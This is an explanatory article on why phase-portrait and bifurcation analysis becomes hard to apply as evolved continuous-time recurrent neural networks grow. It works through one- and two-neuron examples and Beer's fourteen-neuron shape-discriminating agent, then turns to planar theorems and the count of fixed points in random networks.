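# Why phase-portrait and bifurcation analysis breaks down as evolved neural networks grow

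## What does a phase portrait explain about a small evolved network?

A phase portrait is a drawing of how a system can change over time while outside conditions stay fixed. Each point stands for one complete state of the system, and curves through the points show where each state leads. Mathematicians have long drawn phase portraits of pendulums, chemical reactions and animal populations. Since the 1990s, researchers have also drawn them for small artificial neural networks that control simulated creatures, to find out how those networks produce behaviour. A bifurcation diagram shows how the portrait changes as one of the system's parameters changes.

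Phase portraits and bifurcation diagrams work well for networks of one, two or three neurons but become impractical for larger ones. A large network has too many dimensions to draw and too many parameters to vary. Its inputs rarely stay constant, and its activity may have no structure simple enough to draw.

### Networks that nobody designed

To evolve a network, a researcher fixes the number of neurons, writes a formula that scores behaviour, and leaves the connection strengths to a search. Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer used this procedure on a feeding problem in *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits* (2007). A simulated animal smells one of two foods, opens or closes its mouth, and after a delay receives a positive or negative signal. In one environment only the first food is edible, and in the other only the second is. The environment can switch without warning.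 The search began with 500 networks with random parameters. In each generation, the program scored every network on how closely its mouth movements matched the correct ones, kept the top 5% unchanged, and filled the remaining places with mutated or recombined versions of networks picked by rank. The best three-neuron circuit scored 99.97% on new sequences of ten trials.

Selection acted only on the score, so the researchers had 21 numbers that worked but no explanation of why. After each switch of environment, the circuit made one mistake, received the negative signal and then behaved correctly, although its connection strengths never changed during its lifetime. It had to be storing the current environment somewhere other than in those strengths.

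### The equation

The standard controller in this line of work is the continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN. "Recurrent" means that the neurons feed back on one another. For a network of N neurons the equation is

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ,  for i = 1, …, N

with these symbols:

- yᵢ is the state of neuron i, loosely comparable to the voltage of a nerve cell, and dyᵢ/dt is its rate of change.
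- τᵢ is the neuron's time constant. A large value makes the neuron slow.
- wⱼᵢ is the weight of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, positive if j excites i and negative if j inhibits it. A neuron can also connect to itself, with weight wᵢᵢ.
- θⱼ is the bias of neuron j, which shifts the state at which the neuron becomes active.
- σ is the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that turns any state into an output between 0 and 1.
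- Iᵢ is the input from outside the network, for instance from a sensor.

The term −yᵢ is a leak that makes a neuron drift back to zero when it receives nothing. The sum adds the outputs of all the neurons, each multiplied by its weight. Evolution sets the time constants, weights and biases, and usually the strengths of the sensor connections. *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) describes the model as simple but "dynamically-universal", meaning roughly that a CTRNN with enough neurons can imitate any smooth dynamical system for a finite time.

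### The vocabulary

*The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) defines a dynamical system as a set of times, a set of possible states, and a rule that turns the state at one time into the state at another. The set of possible states is the state space. For a CTRNN it has one axis per neuron, so the state of a three-neuron circuit at any instant is a point in three-dimensional space. The point moves over time, and its path is a trajectory.

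The phase portrait is the collection of all trajectories. Nobody can draw them all, so Dercole and Rinaldi (2011), in *Dynamical Systems and Their Bifurcations*, recommend drawing a skeleton of a few strategic trajectories from which a reader can infer the others. The most important part of the skeleton is the fixed point (or equilibrium), a state that does not change if left alone. A fixed point is stable if all nearby states move towards it, and a repellor if they all move away. At a saddle in the plane, two trajectories run into the fixed point and almost every other one nearby eventually veers off. The skeleton may also contain a limit cycle, a closed loop that the state travels around forever, as in a network that produces a walking rhythm.

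Stable fixed points and stable limit cycles are attractors, sets of states on which nearby trajectories settle. Every attractor has a basin, the region of starting states that lead to it. In two dimensions, the border between two basins typically consists of the trajectories that run into a saddle, so a phase portrait should include saddles even though the system never comes to rest on one in practice.

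To find out whether a fixed point is stable, one computes the Jacobian at that point. This matrix's entry in row i and column j measures how much a small change in neuron j's state alters the rate at which neuron i's state changes. For a CTRNN, that entry is wⱼᵢσ′(yⱼ + θⱼ)/τᵢ, where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function, with a further 1/τᵢ subtracted on the diagonal because of the leak. The real parts of the matrix's eigenvalues are the growth rates of small disturbances, so the point is stable if all of them are negative and unstable if any is positive. If eigenvalues are complex, the state spirals as it approaches or leaves the point.

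All this assumes that the weights, biases and inputs are fixed. If one of them changes slightly, the portrait usually deforms slightly and keeps the same attractors, repellors and saddles. At certain critical values the portrait changes in kind, which is called a bifurcation. Dercole and Rinaldi describe bifurcations as collisions between parts of the skeleton. In the most common one, the fold or saddle-node bifurcation, a stable fixed point and an unstable one approach each other, merge and vanish. Varying a single parameter is enough to cause this, so the fold has codimension one.

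### One neuron, worked through

A single neuron that excites itself shows most of this with school calculus. Take a time constant of 1 and a self-weight of 8, and write b for the bias and the input added together. (Defining the state so as to leave out the constant input makes this sum the only thing that counts.) The equation becomes

dy/dt = −y + 8s(y + b)

where s is the logistic function. The state space is a line. Fixed points are the values of y at which the right-hand side is zero, that is, y = 8s(y + b). This has no tidy solution for y, but it is easy to turn around. Write x = y + b for the total drive to the neuron. Then the condition reads

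b = x − 8s(x)

and each x gives exactly one b. The question becomes how many values of x share the same b.

The slope of this curve is 1 − 8s′(x). Far from zero the logistic function is nearly flat, so the slope is close to 1 and the curve rises. Near zero s′ reaches its largest value, one quarter, and the slope is 1 − 2 = −1. The curve therefore rises, falls and rises again, and it turns where 8s′(x) = 1. Since s′ = s(1 − s), the turning points satisfy s² − s + 1/8 = 0, which gives s ≈ 0.146 and s ≈ 0.854. The corresponding drives, from x = ln(s/(1 − s)), are about −1.763 and +1.763. Putting them back into the formula for b gives

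b ≈ −1.763 − 1.172 ≈ −2.93 and b ≈ 1.763 − 6.828 ≈ −5.07.

For any b between these two values, the curve passes through the same height three times, so the neuron has three fixed points. Outside this range it has one.

Stability follows from the same slope. With one neuron the Jacobian is a single number, −1 + 8s′(x), which is the slope of the curve with its sign reversed. Fixed points on the two rising stretches are therefore stable, and those on the falling stretch are unstable. At b = −4, for example, the neuron has stable fixed points at y ≈ 0.17 and y ≈ 7.83, and an unstable one at y = 4 separates their basins. A neuron that starts at 3.9 settles to the lower state, and one that starts at 4.1 settles to the upper. The two folds occur at b ≈ −2.93, where the lower state collides with the unstable point and both vanish, and at b ≈ −5.07, where the same happens to the upper state.

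The curve can fold only if the self-weight w is greater than 4, because s′ never exceeds one quarter. Below that value, the neuron has one resting state for every input.

If b rises slowly from −6 to −2 and then slowly returns, the neuron follows the stable state it is in until that state disappears.

| b | Resting state y, b rising | Resting state y, b falling |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
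| −5 | 0.06 | 7.21 |
| −4 | 0.17 | 7.83 |
| −3 | 0.79 | 7.94 |
| −2 | 7.98 | 7.98 |

As b rises, the neuron stays low until b passes −2.93, then jumps to the upper state. As b falls, it stays high until b passes −5.07. Between these folds its state depends on its history, an effect called hysteresis, which gives the neuron a memory. If b is −4, a brief input of +2 raises it to −2, where only the upper state exists, and y starts to climb. Once y passes 4, which takes a little over two time constants, the input can stop and the neuron will still reach the upper state and stay there. If the input ends sooner, the neuron drops back to the lower state.

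### Two neurons

The state space of a two-neuron network is a plane, with y₁ on the horizontal axis and y₂ on the vertical. Beer (1995) studied small circuits like this in *On the Dynamics of Small Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, using a mixture of elementary analysis and numerical work. Each neuron has a curve, called a nullcline or isocline, along which its state is momentarily constant. The two curves divide the plane into zones, and within a zone each neuron is either rising or falling, so a single arrow can show the general direction of travel. Trajectories cross neuron 1's nullcline vertically, because only y₂ is changing there, and neuron 2's horizontally. Where the curves meet, neither neuron is changing, so the network is at a fixed point.

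The one-neuron calculation reappears here. Setting the rate of change of y₁ to zero gives

w₂₁σ(y₂ + θ₂) = y₁ − w₁₁σ(y₁ + θ₁) − I₁

and the right-hand side is the rising, falling and rising curve from before whenever the self-weight w₁₁ exceeds 4. A bent nullcline can meet the other one several times, which is how a pair of neurons comes to have several resting states. Changing the input I₁ shifts the bent curve while the other stays put. When two meeting points slide together and the curves pull apart, a stable point and a saddle have vanished in a fold.

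Two neurons can also oscillate, unlike one, because a state can return to an earlier position in a plane but not on a line. When the real part of a pair of complex eigenvalues at a resting state changes from negative to positive, nearby states begin to spiral away from it, and a limit cycle can appear around it. This is a Hopf bifurcation, and it explains how a circuit starts to oscillate. Changing the neurons' time constants can turn a resting circuit into a rhythmic one without moving any fixed point, because the time constants affect the eigenvalues but not the nullclines.

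Another advantage of two dimensions is that few kinds of attractor are possible. Trajectories cannot cross, and in a plane this restricts them so much that, as Dercole and Rinaldi note, the attractors can only be equilibria or limit cycles. Systems with three or more dimensions can also have tori, on which a trajectory winds forever without repeating itself, and strange attractors, on which neighbouring trajectories keep separating and the behaviour is chaotic.

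### Where the feeding circuit kept its memory

Phattanasri and colleagues explained their three-neuron circuit with five phase portraits. A phase portrait requires constant input, and this circuit's inputs change, but they switch between only a handful of values. The researchers therefore drew one portrait for each situation: no input, the first smell, the second smell, the positive signal and the negative signal. The circuit has one stable fixed point under the second smell or the negative signal, and two in each of the other situations.

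The circuit's memory depends on the phase portrait for no input, which has two stable points, one for each environment. The circuit keeps track of its environment by which point's basin its state is in. If the first food has been edible, the state is in the right-hand basin. When the smell arrives, the mouth opens, the positive signal follows, and the state returns to the right-hand basin. After the environment switches, the same smell opens the mouth again, which is now a mistake, and the negative signal moves the state to the left, so that it is in the left-hand basin when the signal stops. The next time the smell arrives, the state starts from a different place and follows a different path, and the mouth closes. The mechanism is the single neuron's hysteresis with one or two more dimensions, in which a temporary input moves the state across a basin boundary and the state stays on the other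 side after the input ends.

The attractors alone did not explain everything, because the state often had no time to reach one before the input changed. The researchers also had to follow the paths in between. Testing showed that the circuit kept working with delays longer than any in its evolutionary history, and the portraits explain why. If a resting state holds the memory, the memory should last through a longer delay, because a resting state does not fade.

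For any fixed input, a complete phase portrait shows every long-run behaviour open to the network and which starting states lead to each. The bifurcation diagram adds how far a parameter can move before that set of behaviours changes. With the single neuron at b = −4, the nearest folds lie about 1.07 away on either side. Once settled, the neuron will therefore hold either of its states against any input smaller than that, however long the input lasts and however it varies. Testing a finite number of inputs could not have established this.

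## How far did the analysis get with a fourteen-neuron agent?

The feeding circuit was easy to draw because it had three neurons and only five possible inputs. In 2003, four years before that study, Beer had tried the same tools on a harder case, a fourteen-neuron network that steers a moving body and receives continually changing inputs. He explained most of what the agent does and made correct predictions. But he did this without a phase portrait of the whole system, and some of his most useful pictures depended on choices he made by trying alternatives and looking at the results.

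### The agent and its task

The agent is a disc 30 units wide that slides left and right along the floor of a simulated world while one object at a time falls towards it. The agent should finish underneath circles and well away from diamonds. The circles are 30 units wide. The diamonds have 30-unit sides, so they measure about 42.4 units from corner to corner.

Seven rays fan out upwards from the agent. When an object crosses a ray, the matching sensory neuron receives an input that grows as the object gets closer. The seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which all connect to one another. The interneurons feed two motor neurons, and the difference between their outputs sets the agent's speed and direction. The left half of the network mirrors the right half.

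Beer ran the evolutionary search fourteen times with small variations, and seven runs produced agents that scored above 90%. He analysed only the best one, which scored 99.83% on the 24 drops that evolution used for scoring and averaged 97.08% on 10,000 drops from random positions. A few errors are unavoidable. If a diamond starts exactly above the agent's centre, the agent will always catch it, because nothing in the symmetrical arrangement pushes the agent to either side.

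The agent first centers the object in its view, whatever the shape, then sweeps back and forth underneath it. The sweeps shrink until the agent stops if the object is a circle, and end in a large movement away if it is a diamond.

Before looking inside the network, Beer tested the agent on shapes it had not encountered during evolution, which were blends ranging from a circle (0) to a diamond (1). The agent caught most blends below about 0.3 and avoided most of those above it, except for a band around 0.85 that it caught even though those objects are nearly diamonds. Tests with ellipses, wedges and flat lines showed that the agent responds mainly to an object's width, with the boundary between catching and avoiding at about 33 units and the unexpected band of catches at about 40.

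### A system that never settles

The fourteen neuron states and the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent make up a sixteen-dimensional state space. The object falls at a constant speed, so its vertical position always decreases and the full system has no fixed points or limit cycles. It therefore lacks the structures that make a phase portrait readable, and all the behaviour takes place while the object falls.

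Beer instead looked at projections, which plot a few variables and ignore the rest. Sixteen variables give 560 possible sets of three. After examining various projections, he chose the object's horizontal position, its vertical position and the output of interneuron 9.

In this projection, the 24 circle trajectories form two bundles, one for objects that start on the left and one for those that start on the right. The bundles wind around each other as the agent sweeps, crossing three times. They then merge on the midline where a fourth crossing would come, with the agent under the circle. As Beer gradually changed the circle into a diamond, the bundles unwound. Each crossing came earlier in the fall, and fewer trajectories reached the merger. Halfway between the shapes, the bundles missed each other completely. At a blend of 0.8, they merged at the third crossing instead of the fourth, which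 accounts for the odd band of catches. With a full diamond, they crossed twice and separated.

Two curves that meet in a projection may be far apart in the full space, so Beer checked the merger in other projections and found that the bundles really do come together.

The explanation also predicted something new, which is a better reason to trust it. If wider objects unwind the bundles, then diamonds wider than any the agent had met should make the bundles merge at the second crossing, and still wider ones at the first. Beer tested diamonds up to 100 units wide. The agent caught those between about 47.7 and 54.5 units, and its catch rate began to climb again from about 59 units. Evolution had not selected for either effect, and neither was visible in the ordinary test scores.

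### Holding the object still

The winding bundles describe the behaviour but don't show what causes it. To find the cause, Beer separated the network from its surroundings by imagining the object motionless at one place in the agent's view. The seven inputs are then constant, so the network has an ordinary phase portrait of the kind described for the feeding circuit. A portrait drawn this way for a network whose input actually changes is a frozen-input portrait. With the object held still, this network has only fixed points and no limit cycles.

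The wiring makes these fixed points easier to find than fourteen dimensions would suggest. The sensory neurons receive nothing from the rest of the network, so each settles at the value of its own input. The motor neurons send nothing back, so their outputs follow directly from the interneurons. Only the five interneurons need solving together. At a fixed point their states satisfy

yᵢ = Aᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ)

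where i and j run over the five interneurons and Aᵢ is the constant drive that interneuron i receives from the sensory neurons. Fourteen equations reduce to five.

For each stable fixed point, Beer recorded only the horizontal velocity that the motor neurons would produce there. Repeating this for every object position gave him a two-dimensional map. In some regions of the map the velocity brings the object towards the middle of the agent's view, and in others it takes the object away. In a few regions the network has more than one stable fixed point, so the velocity depends on the network's history, as it did for the single neuron with hysteresis. The map is in effect a bifurcation diagram with the object's two coordinates as the parameters. He could draw it on a page because an object of known shape has only two coordinates, whereas two objects falling at once would have needed a four-dimensional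 map.

When Beer drew the actual trajectories on this map, they showed why the agent sweeps back and forth. A circle starts in a region where the network steers the agent to centre it. The neurons take time to respond to their changing inputs, so the agent is still moving when the circle reaches the midline, and it overshoots. On the far side, another centring region turns the agent back, and it overshoots again. Beer called this lag "neuronal inertia". When he reduced it by shortening the interneurons' time constants, the agent became much worse at telling the shapes apart.

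This result limits what frozen-input portraits can explain. They show where the network is heading at each moment, but the agent's behaviour depends on how far the network lags behind. The agent could not do its job if its network always sat at the fixed point for its present input.

Catches happen in a diamond-shaped zone on the midline where the only stable fixed point has zero velocity. A circle trajectory that enters this zone with little inertia left stays there. For diamonds, the regions that drive the agent away are larger and reach higher, and they push trajectories away before they can settle.

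The map also gave rough numbers. Its borders lie where the edge of the object just touches a ray. For a diamond of width w, the top of the stopping zone is therefore at height mw/2, where m is the slope of one particular ray, so a wider object has a higher zone. For objects 30 units wide, the fourth crossing of the midline comes about 13.6 units below the top of the zone. If a catch always needs that margin, then a crossing at height h should begin to produce catches when mw/2 − 13.6 = h, or

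w = 2(h + 13.6)/m.

Beer solved this for the other three crossings and got fairly accurate values for the widths at which the extra catches begin. The formula shows that the geometry of the rays sets the spacing of the bands, but it is not derived from the network's weights, since the crossing heights and the margin both come from simulated trajectories.

### Why some trajectories escape

Some trajectories enter the stopping zone and then leave it, and the map alone is not enough to explain which ones. Beer compared four cases: a circle caught, a circle wrongly avoided, a diamond avoided and a diamond wrongly caught. In all four, the network was heading for a fixed point with zero velocity while the object was in the zone. It got there in time in the two catches, but in the other two cases the object left the zone first, because the network was in a different state when the object entered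 and the object followed a different path.

To draw this, Beer had to project the network's activity onto one axis. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of variables along which the data vary most. The first component captures the most variation, but he plotted the second because the trajectories overlapped less.

That is a reasonable way to get a readable figure, and it does not make the explanation wrong. But interneuron 9 was chosen in much the same way. Neither choice followed a general rule, so someone who evolved a new agent would have to start looking again.

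### Cutting a connection

Beer's last step was to find out which neurons produce the map. Interneuron 10, the middle one of the five, is off most of the time. Removing it lowered diamond avoidance only from 99.38% to 99.18%, but lowered circle catching from 95.08% to 88.77%. Beer attributed the larger drop to a small but crucial effect at one point in the behaviour and left the neuron out of the rest of the analysis. The remaining four interneurons form two mirror-image pairs, a circuit that is much easier to think about, but the analysis does not explain the roughly six percentage points of circle catching lost without interneuron 10.

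For each of the four interneurons, he worked out the velocity map that its own connections to the motors would produce. The sum of the four maps closely matched the real one. The match cannot be exact, because the logistic function of a sum is not the sum of the logistic functions. The stopping zone arises because, when an object covers the five central rays or all seven, inhibition from the sensory neurons outweighs the excitation and all four interneurons go quiet.

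Interneuron 9 drives the sweeps in one direction. During the last sweep before a catch, interneuron 12 also becomes active and inhibits interneuron 9, which ends the movement early. If this inhibition is what ends the sweep, cutting the connection from 12 to 9 just as the object enters the stopping zone should let the sweep continue. When Beer made that cut in the simulation, interneuron 9 stayed active longer, and the agent overshot and went on to avoid the circles.

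This is good evidence because the cut removed one connection at one moment and caused the failure he had predicted. The study is also an unusual example of dynamical explanation because it ends by assigning particular jobs to named parts. Zednik (2011) uses it, together with a model of how infants reach for hidden objects, to challenge the received view of dynamical explanation.

### What the account leaves out

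Beer wrote that even for this relatively simple agent it was "quite impossible to fully visualize or characterize its complete 16-dimensional dynamics". He did not think this mattered much, because a behaving agent visits only a tiny fraction of its state space and an analyst can concentrate on the variables that are important there. Many quantitative tools of dynamical systems theory also work without visualization.

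His own results partly support him. The three-variable picture predicted behaviour with objects far outside the range used during evolution, which a summary of the usual trajectories probably would not have done. But an account of the visited region cannot rule out hidden attractors elsewhere, as a complete portrait of the feeding circuit does for each of its inputs. Such an account also helps only once somebody knows which variables matter. Here, looking at projections was enough to identify them because there were few variables.

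Beer asked for new tools to reduce the number of dimensions systematically and to analyze non-autonomous systems, whose rules change over time because their input does. Separating an agent from its world always produces such a system. Holding the object still is rigorous only when the network settles much faster than its input changes, and in this agent the two timescales overlap.

He also left open whether other agents evolved on the same task would work the same way. He and his colleagues had compared many successful evolved walking circuits, but nobody had yet done this for agents evolved on this task.

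*Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, a paper Fitzpatrick wrote for a course at MIT, gives some idea of what such a comparison might find. He evolved agents with the same arrangement of seven, five and two neurons, but with a wider fan of rays. His agents also used the object's width, but they committed to a response differently. Both researchers switched circles to diamonds, or the reverse, in mid-fall. Beer's agent remained sensitive to the switch until very late, and its commitment to one response came and went as it swept. The agent Fitzpatrick analysed responded to a switch only if it came early enough, and after that its response was settled.

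Fitzpatrick considered networks of this type hard to analyse beyond two neurons, so he experimented on the agent's behaviour first. He let one sensor receive the signal for the opposite shape while the others received the true one, and found that only two of the seven mattered for telling the shapes apart. A circle activated these two sensors at separate times with a gap in between, while a diamond activated them for overlapping periods. By changing the gap artificially, he could move the agent's behaviour all the way from attraction to avoidance.

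He had less success inside the network. Every interneuron's activity correlated with the object's width, as one would expect when every sensory neuron feeds every interneuron and the interneurons all feed one another, so correlation could not identify the neurons that mattered. Disturbing them one at a time worked better. A brief push to either of two interneurons, within a limited period, could reverse the agent's response, while pushes to the other three had little effect. This was a useful explanation that did not involve a phase portrait.

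### Would it scale?

Nine short commentaries appeared in the same issue as Beer's article, according to the contents list for *Adaptive Behaviour, Volume 11* in dblp, an online computer science bibliography. They include Shimon Edelman's "But Will It Scale Up? Not without Representations" and Thomas Koehnle and Jeffrey Schank's "Power Tools Needed for the Dynamical Toolbox". Beer's seven-page reply, "Arches and Stones in Cognitive Architecture", is in the same issue.

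In this debate, a representation is an internal state that stands for something outside the agent, such as the shape of an object. Representations can make a large network easier to explain. If a group of a thousand neurons stands for "the object is a circle", an analyst can replace a thousand variables with one and explain the network by what its states stand for. Without such groups, the analyst has to explain the network through its dynamics.

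In the 2003 article, Beer reported finding no circle or corner detectors. The agent's behaviour depends on width, but he found no evidence that any combination of interneurons represents width. The interneurons are active at several times during both circle and diamond trials, and the effect of their activity depends on the object's position and the network's state. He thought no single finding of this sort could refute the idea of representation, because people use the word too flexibly. He also accepted that his task favoured his position, since the object is always in view and the agent never has to act on something absent.

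Clark raised a different worry in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*. He admired the analysis but thought it left a question about "scaling up" unanswered. Beer's favourite projection mixes variables of the environment, the body and the network as if they were the same kind of thing. Clark imagined a child playing the circles-and-diamonds task as a video game. She may make a move, know at once that it is wrong, and be unable to stop. An explanation of the child should distinguish what she knows from what her hand does, and a description that treats every variable alike might hide the difference. Beer's agent has no such gap, because the same neurons produce both its judgement and its movement. Clark suspected that agents which really know a circle from a diamond would contain inner states that code for the shape.

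De Pinedo and Noble, in *Mind/body problems?*, shared Beer's doubts about representations but thought that a dynamical description was not enough. They thought it would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to work out from that description alone that the agent's complex dynamics served to catch circles and avoid diamonds. In their view, cognitive science therefore needs to describe both an agent's dynamics and what the agent is for, even when the agent is simple.

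Neither objection is about the number of neurons. If Clark is right, a complete sixteen-dimensional portrait, even if somebody could draw it, would leave out a distinction that matters in more sophisticated agents. Beer's results do not settle whether Clark is right, because the agent is too simple to have the distinction. De Pinedo and Noble's objection seems easier to answer, because Beer did use the description they wanted. He chose what to plot by asking what makes the agent catch or avoid. But this means an analyst needs to know what a network is for before simplifying it, and that may be hard to say for a large network with many uses.

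### Twenty-two neurons

One of Beer's earlier projects used a larger network and a task that required acting on something absent. In *Evolution and Analysis of Dynamical Neural Networks for Agents* (1999), Gallagher and Beer evolved a one-legged agent that walks until it is underneath a falling object. Its network has fifteen sensory neurons, four interneurons and three motor neurons, with 94 parameters. The connections run in both directions, so the sensory neurons are part of the feedback loop, and the shortcut that reduces the circle-catcher's fourteen equations to five cannot be used.

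Gallagher and Beer explained the best walker in words and with plots of neural activity over time. They selectively removed neurons and found that two motor neurons and the leg-angle sensors produce the basic swing. Only five of the fifteen distance sensors respond to objects. When an object crosses one of the outer four, an interneuron that normally keeps the foot up switches off, and the agent steps towards the object. When the object reaches the central sensor, that sensor inhibits the two motor neurons that swing the leg, the foot stays up, and the agent swings its leg in place until the object arrives.

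This explanation is clear, and the four other walkers they evolved worked in a broadly similar way. But it includes no map of fixed points and no calculation of where the network changes from stepping to swinging in place. Gallagher and Beer said they omitted a rigorous mathematical analysis for lack of space, and pointed to earlier analyses of other evolved circuits. The walker is therefore better evidence of how far they took the method with 22 neurons than of how far it could go.

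Gallagher and Beer then used almost the same network for a memory task. While the agent stayed still, it could watch the object fall. Once it began to move, it lost its sight for good and had to stop in the right place without seeing the object. Two of the three evolutionary runs produced agents that did this fairly well. One seemed to have learned a set of fixed destinations and could not stop at positions in between, while the other managed most of the range. Gallagher and Beer plotted the activity of the main neurons during a catch, but did not establish whether a single neuron, a group of neurons or no identifiable part of the network holds the object's position while the agent moves blind.

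## What does each added neuron cost?

Each added neuron adds a dimension to the state space. This mostly means more of the same work, with more states to sample, fixed points to find, and basin boundaries to trace. Going from two neurons to three also makes analysis harder in a different way, because several theorems that make planar systems easy to analyse do not hold in higher dimensions.

### More of the same work

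A grid with ten values of each neuron's state has 100 points for two neurons, 1,000 for three, and 10¹⁴ for fourteen, the number in Beer's circle-catching agent. A computer that calculates the direction of movement at a million points a second would finish the fourteen-neuron grid in about three years and a twenty-neuron grid in about three million years.

Finding the fixed points, cycles and boundaries directly is less wasteful than using a grid, but their number can also grow exponentially as neurons are added. For example, fourteen unconnected copies of the single bistable neuron with b = −4 have 3¹⁴ = 4,782,969 fixed points, because each copy has three. A fixed point of the network is stable only if every neuron is at one of its two stable states, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 of them are stable. Each added neuron triples the number of fixed points and doubles the number of stable ones.

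The analysis must also locate the boundaries between the 16,384 basins. Each boundary has one dimension less than the state space, so it is a point for one neuron, a curve for two and a thirteen-dimensional surface for fourteen. In this network, the boundaries pass through the 14 × 2¹³ = 114,688 saddles at which one neuron is at its unstable midpoint and the other thirteen are at stable states.

The unconnected network is only an illustration. It has millions of fixed points but is easy to understand, because one neuron's phase portrait describes all fourteen. Having many fixed points is an obstacle only when interactions between neurons prevent us from analyzing the network in separate parts.

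Interaction can also raise or lower the number of fixed points. Two neurons with a bias of −4 and no connections have one fixed point between them. If each connects to the other with weight 8, the pair has three, because any fixed point at which the two neurons are equal has to satisfy the bistable neuron's equation. Two bistable neurons have nine fixed points together, but only five if the first inhibits the second with weight −3. When the first neuron is at its low state, the second still has three fixed points. When the first is at its middle or high state, the inhibition lowers the second neuron's b to about −5.5 or −6.9, below the fold at −5.07, so the second has only one fixed point in each case.

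The wiring matters as well. Only five neurons in Beer's agent feed back on one another, and a grid for five has 100,000 points.

### What a plane guarantees

Trajectories cannot cross in any number of dimensions, because the state at a crossing would have two different futures. This rule is so restrictive in a plane because a closed curve separates the inside from the outside.

A trajectory that stays in a bounded region of the plane and keeps away from fixed points must return repeatedly to the neighbourhood of some state. There it repeatedly crosses a short line drawn across the flow. If its first two crossings coincide, the trajectory is a cycle. If they differ, the path between them and the piece of line joining them form a closed loop. The trajectory cannot cross its own path, and the flow crosses the short line in only one direction, so once the trajectory leaves one side of the loop,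 it can never return to that side. Each later crossing therefore lies further along the line than the one before. The crossings converge to a limit, and the trajectory through that limit is a cycle.

By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, if a planar system has finitely many fixed points, a trajectory that stays in a bounded region approaches a fixed point, a cycle, or a set of fixed points and the trajectories that connect them. A CTRNN's trajectories stay bounded because every output lies between 0 and 1 and the leak pulls extreme states back. So if a two-neuron CTRNN has a single fixed point and it is a repellor, an analyst can conclude without simulation that the network has a limit cycle.

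In three dimensions a curve no longer divides the space, so a trajectory can pass over or under its own earlier path indefinitely without closing up or settling down. The standard example is the Lorenz attractor, produced by a system of three equations, in which the state winds irregularly around two unstable fixed points. The largest Lyapunov exponent, which measures the average exponential rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate, is positive in a chaotic system. If a three-neuron network's only fixed point is a repellor, the analyst knows only that the state keeps moving. The analyst has to simulate the network to find out whether the state moves on a cycle, a torus or a strange attractor, and the simulation may stop before the network reaches its long-run behaviour.

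A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its equations leaves it with the same kind of phase portrait. Peixoto proved in 1962 that typical systems on a closed, orientable surface such as a sphere are structurally stable. These systems have finitely many fixed points and cycles, and a tiny adjustment turns any other system into a structurally stable one. A version of this result holds for a bounded region of the plane that trajectories enter and never leave. This is why a two-neuron bifurcation diagram can consist of regions, each with one kind of portrait, separated by thin boundaries.

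Smale showed in 1966 that the result does not extend to higher dimensions. He constructed a four-dimensional system with no structurally stable system near it, and other mathematicians later found three-dimensional examples. Near such a system, arbitrarily small changes keep altering the phase portrait, so bifurcations can fill a whole region of a bifurcation diagram. Some of these alterations may be too small to affect an agent's behaviour, and Smale's construction does not imply that evolved networks lie in such regions. But an analyst studying a network of three or more neurons cannot assume that the diagram has a simple layout.

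### Fixed points and chaos in random networks

These theorems concern what is possible. To learn what is usual in large networks, physicists choose the weights at random and calculate what happens as the number of neurons n goes to infinity. The standard model resembles a CTRNN without biases and with equal time constants:

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ S(xⱼ)

S is an S-shaped function such as the hyperbolic tangent, which runs from −1 to 1 and has slope 1 at zero. Each weight Jᵢⱼ is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance g²/n, so g measures how strongly the neurons affect one another.

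Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers analysed this model in 1988 and found a sharp transition at g = 1. Activity dies away to zero below this value and is chaotic above it. For large n, the eigenvalues of the weight matrix spread evenly over a disc of radius g in the complex plane. In the Jacobian at the zero state, the leak shifts the disc's centre to −1, so when g passes 1 some eigenvalues have positive real parts and the zero state becomes unstable.

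Wainrib and Touboul (2012), in *Topological and Dynamical Complexity of Random Neural Networks*, calculated the average number of fixed points on either side of the transition at g = 1. They used the Kac–Rice formula, which integrates over all states x the probability density of zero velocity times the absolute value of the Jacobian's determinant. The average is close to one below the transition. Just above it, they found that the average grows roughly as exp(n(g − 1)²) and that most of the fixed points are saddles. The Lyapunov exponent also grows as (g − 1)² near the transition, and they conjectured a deep link between the number of fixed points and chaos.

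Later work confirmed that the number of fixed points grows exponentially with n, but corrected Wainrib and Touboul's rate. Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2022), in *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, derived the distribution of fixed points for any g above the transition. Near the transition they obtained exp(n(2/3)⁴(g − 1)³), with g − 1 cubed instead of squared, and their numerical counts agreed with this formula and clearly disagreed with the earlier one. With 1,000 neurons and g = 1.1, the leading term is about 22,000 fixed points on the old estimate and 1.2 on the new one. The error probably arose because Wainrib and Touboul used the determinant at the origin for every fixed point, and a small error per neuron becomes large when multiplied by n in an exponent. The correction also removes the match with the Lyapunov exponent, which was Wainrib and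 Touboul's main evidence for the link with chaos.

As g becomes very large, the formula of Stubenrauch and colleagues approaches exp(0.264n). Each added neuron then multiplies the average number of fixed points by about 1.3, compared with 3 for the unconnected bistable neurons. At that rate, 100 neurons still give about 3 × 10¹¹ fixed points. At the moderate value g = 4, the researchers compared their theory with 40,000 fixed points they had found in a single network of 100 neurons. For large n, all the fixed points in the chaotic regime are unstable.

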